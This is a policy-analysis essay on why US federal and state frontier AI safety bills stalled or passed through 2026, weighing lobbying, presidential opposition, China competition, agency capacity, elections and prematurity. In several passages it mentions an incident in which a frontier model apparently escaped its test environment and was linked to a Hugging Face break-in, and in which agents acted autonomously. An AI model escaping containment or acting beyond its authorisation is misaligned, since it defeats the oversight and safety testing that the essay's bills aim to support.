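The record suggests that corporate lobbying is better at stopping bills than at passing them. Nvidia helped to remove the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defence bill, with White House support. But the ban on state AI laws, which large technology companies wanted, lost by 99 votes to 1. A lobbyist can stop a bill by persuading any one of the people with the power to block it, but has to persuade all of them to get a bill passed.

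Some opposition came from outside industry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that civil society and labour groups opposed the Great American AI Act. They disliked its limits on state laws, so company money does not explain their opposition.

### The White House

In September 2026 Trump called warnings that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also quotes his promise that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. His opposition matters because he can veto a bill and because Republican leaders rarely schedule votes on bills he dislikes. That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A single senator can do this, because the Senate can skip its usual procedure only if nobody objects.

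But Congress also passed no frontier safety law in 2023 and 2024, even though President Biden supported testing and reporting requirements. Trump's opposition has not stopped the states either. Illinois passed its audit law after his order, and Republican-governed Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

Trump's opposition is also selective. His administration has used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, a stronger intervention than most of the bills would allow. He seems to object more to rules that would also bind his own administration than to government power over AI companies.

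### Fear of losing to China

Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. Fear of losing that competition probably does discourage Congress from slowing American companies, but it is also the main reason for chip controls. If it were the decisive factor, strict chip controls should have passed easily.

Fear of China makes an argument more persuasive in Washington, but people can use it to support opposing policies. In a single month of 2025, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act and the administration approved H200 sales to China. Nvidia had persuaded officials that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, so both supporters and opponents of chip controls claimed to be protecting the American lead.

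Competition with China also does little to explain why state proposals have stalled. Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message. His economic worry was about California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### Thin government capacity

An agency cannot approve models without people who can evaluate them. Tech Policy Press's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a spending package that allowed CAISI up to $10 million and provided at least $55 million for other AI measurement work at NIST. Even if Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the new regulator would need many times CAISI's budget.

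How much government staff and expertise a duty requires helps to explain whether it becomes law. A state that requires companies to publish plans or report incidents needs only a small office to receive the documents. Requiring audits costs the state little more, because the company pays the auditor. Requiring approval before release would take government experts, and no state has enacted such a requirement.

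Weak capacity is better understood as a result of Congress's priorities than as a reason for its failure to pass a law, since Congress could create the capacity in the same bill. The Great American AI Act, for example, would have raised CAISI's budget tenfold. Opponents can still use a lack of staff as a reason to reject new duties.

### What changed in 2026

#### The summer's incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face made bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act easier to introduce. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, thought a bipartisan bill as serious as the FRONTIER Act would have been unrealistic not long before. The FRONTIER Act did not originate with the break-in, because Obernolte and Trahan had already published most of its ideas in June.

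Bills have been much easier to introduce than to pass. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on 15 September that Congress had no timetable for votes on three Senate proposals from Kennedy, Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders. Hawley's was a safety bill, and Sanders's would ban superintelligence. Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards. WLRN reported that Johnson had said AI legislation could not be rushed. AI companies responded faster with pauses and a voluntary accord, which may have reduced the pressure for a law.

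#### Public opinion and the elections

Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll is weaker evidence of demand for frontier safety rules than it looks, because it combined AI and data centres, so voters angry about rising electricity bills and voters afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer.

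Congress responded first to electricity costs. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), in late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on those costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers. State chatbot laws fit the same pattern, in which legislators act sooner on harms that voters can see in their own homes. Few voters have direct experience of a frontier model escaping its test environment.

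The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They will choose the committee chairmen and decide which bills get a vote, which removes one obstacle. But most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

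Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Their plans, as listed by Crowell & Moring, range from required incident reports to a ban on superintelligence. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, wants independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties, may help Democrats find a bill Republicans can support.

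#### A bill that has to pass

The chip measures instead advanced through the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be responsible for the first failure. A measure included in the bill doesn't need separate floor time, and a president who dislikes that measure would have to veto the whole bill to stop it.

The defence bill alone was not enough, because the GAIN AI Act had tried that route in 2025 and failed. Nvidia's political position had changed since then. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Lau and colleagues say his return added momentum to the chip bills. Johnson and Jeffries then supported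 adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

### A general explanation or a list

One explanation fits most of these cases. A bill becomes law only if everyone with the power to block it lets it through, and the people who would bear its costs have strong reasons to find someone who will block it. Frontier safety rules impose definite costs on a few wealthy companies to reduce the chance of a disaster that may never happen. A politician who blocks them therefore risks little, at least until something goes badly wrong.

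The cases differ mainly in how heavily the duty burdened companies and how politically difficult it was to block. SB 53 placed a much lighter burden on companies than SB 1047, so fewer of them fought it. Chatbot laws protect children, and a politician who blocks one has to explain that to parents. The defence bill and Nvidia's scandal made chip controls harder to block. Committees, preemption and lobbying are therefore ways of blocking a bill rather than separate reasons proposals stall.

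The explanation can fit almost any outcome in hindsight, so it needs a test it could fail. It predicts that the Congress of 2027 will require incident reporting or audits before it requires approval of models, and that any approval law will follow a new disaster or be attached to a must-pass bill. The explanation is wrong if Congress passes the MONITOR Act on its own in a year without such a disaster.

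This explanation also fits Illinois only partly. The state required audits, which companies must have liked less than simple disclosure, and it did so without a disaster to prompt it, since the legislature passed the bill before the Hugging Face break-in. One-party control may have left fewer people able to block the bill, but California also had one-party control in 2024, and the governor's veto was still enough to stop a bill there. Individual decisions matter too much for the explanation to predict whether a particular bill will become law.

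### Were the proposals premature?

Some critics think the delay was right. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), from the free-market Free State Foundation, argues that legislators have had little chance to identify any market failures or to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology. The best evidence for this view is that some early proposals have aged badly. Many plans from 2023 and 2024 focused on a model's public release, but the worst incident of 2026 began during an internal test.

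SB 1047's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation", so it might not have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators in 2024 were trying to avoid obstructing safety tests, and few of them could have known that a test would itself be dangerous.

Mistakes in a statute are also hard to correct. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing reservations about its effect on innovation. Legislators postponed the main duties in 2025 and have since replaced the law with a narrower one, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Companies had spent two years preparing for rules that then changed. On this view, if legislators had waited until 2026, they would have written a better law and companies would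 have wasted less money.

The reply is that these examples count against particular duties, not against acting early. SB 1047's ban might not have covered the break-in, but other parts of the bill would have applied. OpenAI would have had to protect its models, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and, before training began, have a way to shut the models down. The bill also counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as an incident if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might therefore have had to report its agents' behaviour in May or June, weeks before the break-in, although it could have argued that the risk was not yet clear.

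Legislators can also make a law easier to correct. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its compute threshold starting in 2027, and the Great American AI Act's preemption would have expired after three years. These provisions reduce the harm from an early mistake, though they leave companies less certain about future rules.

Waiting helps only if better evidence arrives, and some of the stalled proposals were meant to supply it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need. Even Newsom, in his message vetoing the earlier SB 1047, wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The case for waiting is therefore strong against the licensing plans of 2023, which depended on tests that did not exist, but weak against incident reporting, which helps officials learn how dangerous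 AI is and requires little prior knowledge of the danger.

A legislature that waits for clear evidence also has to allow for the delay between passing a law and enforcing it. Illinois's audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and most duties in the draft SAFE AI Act would be delayed as long.
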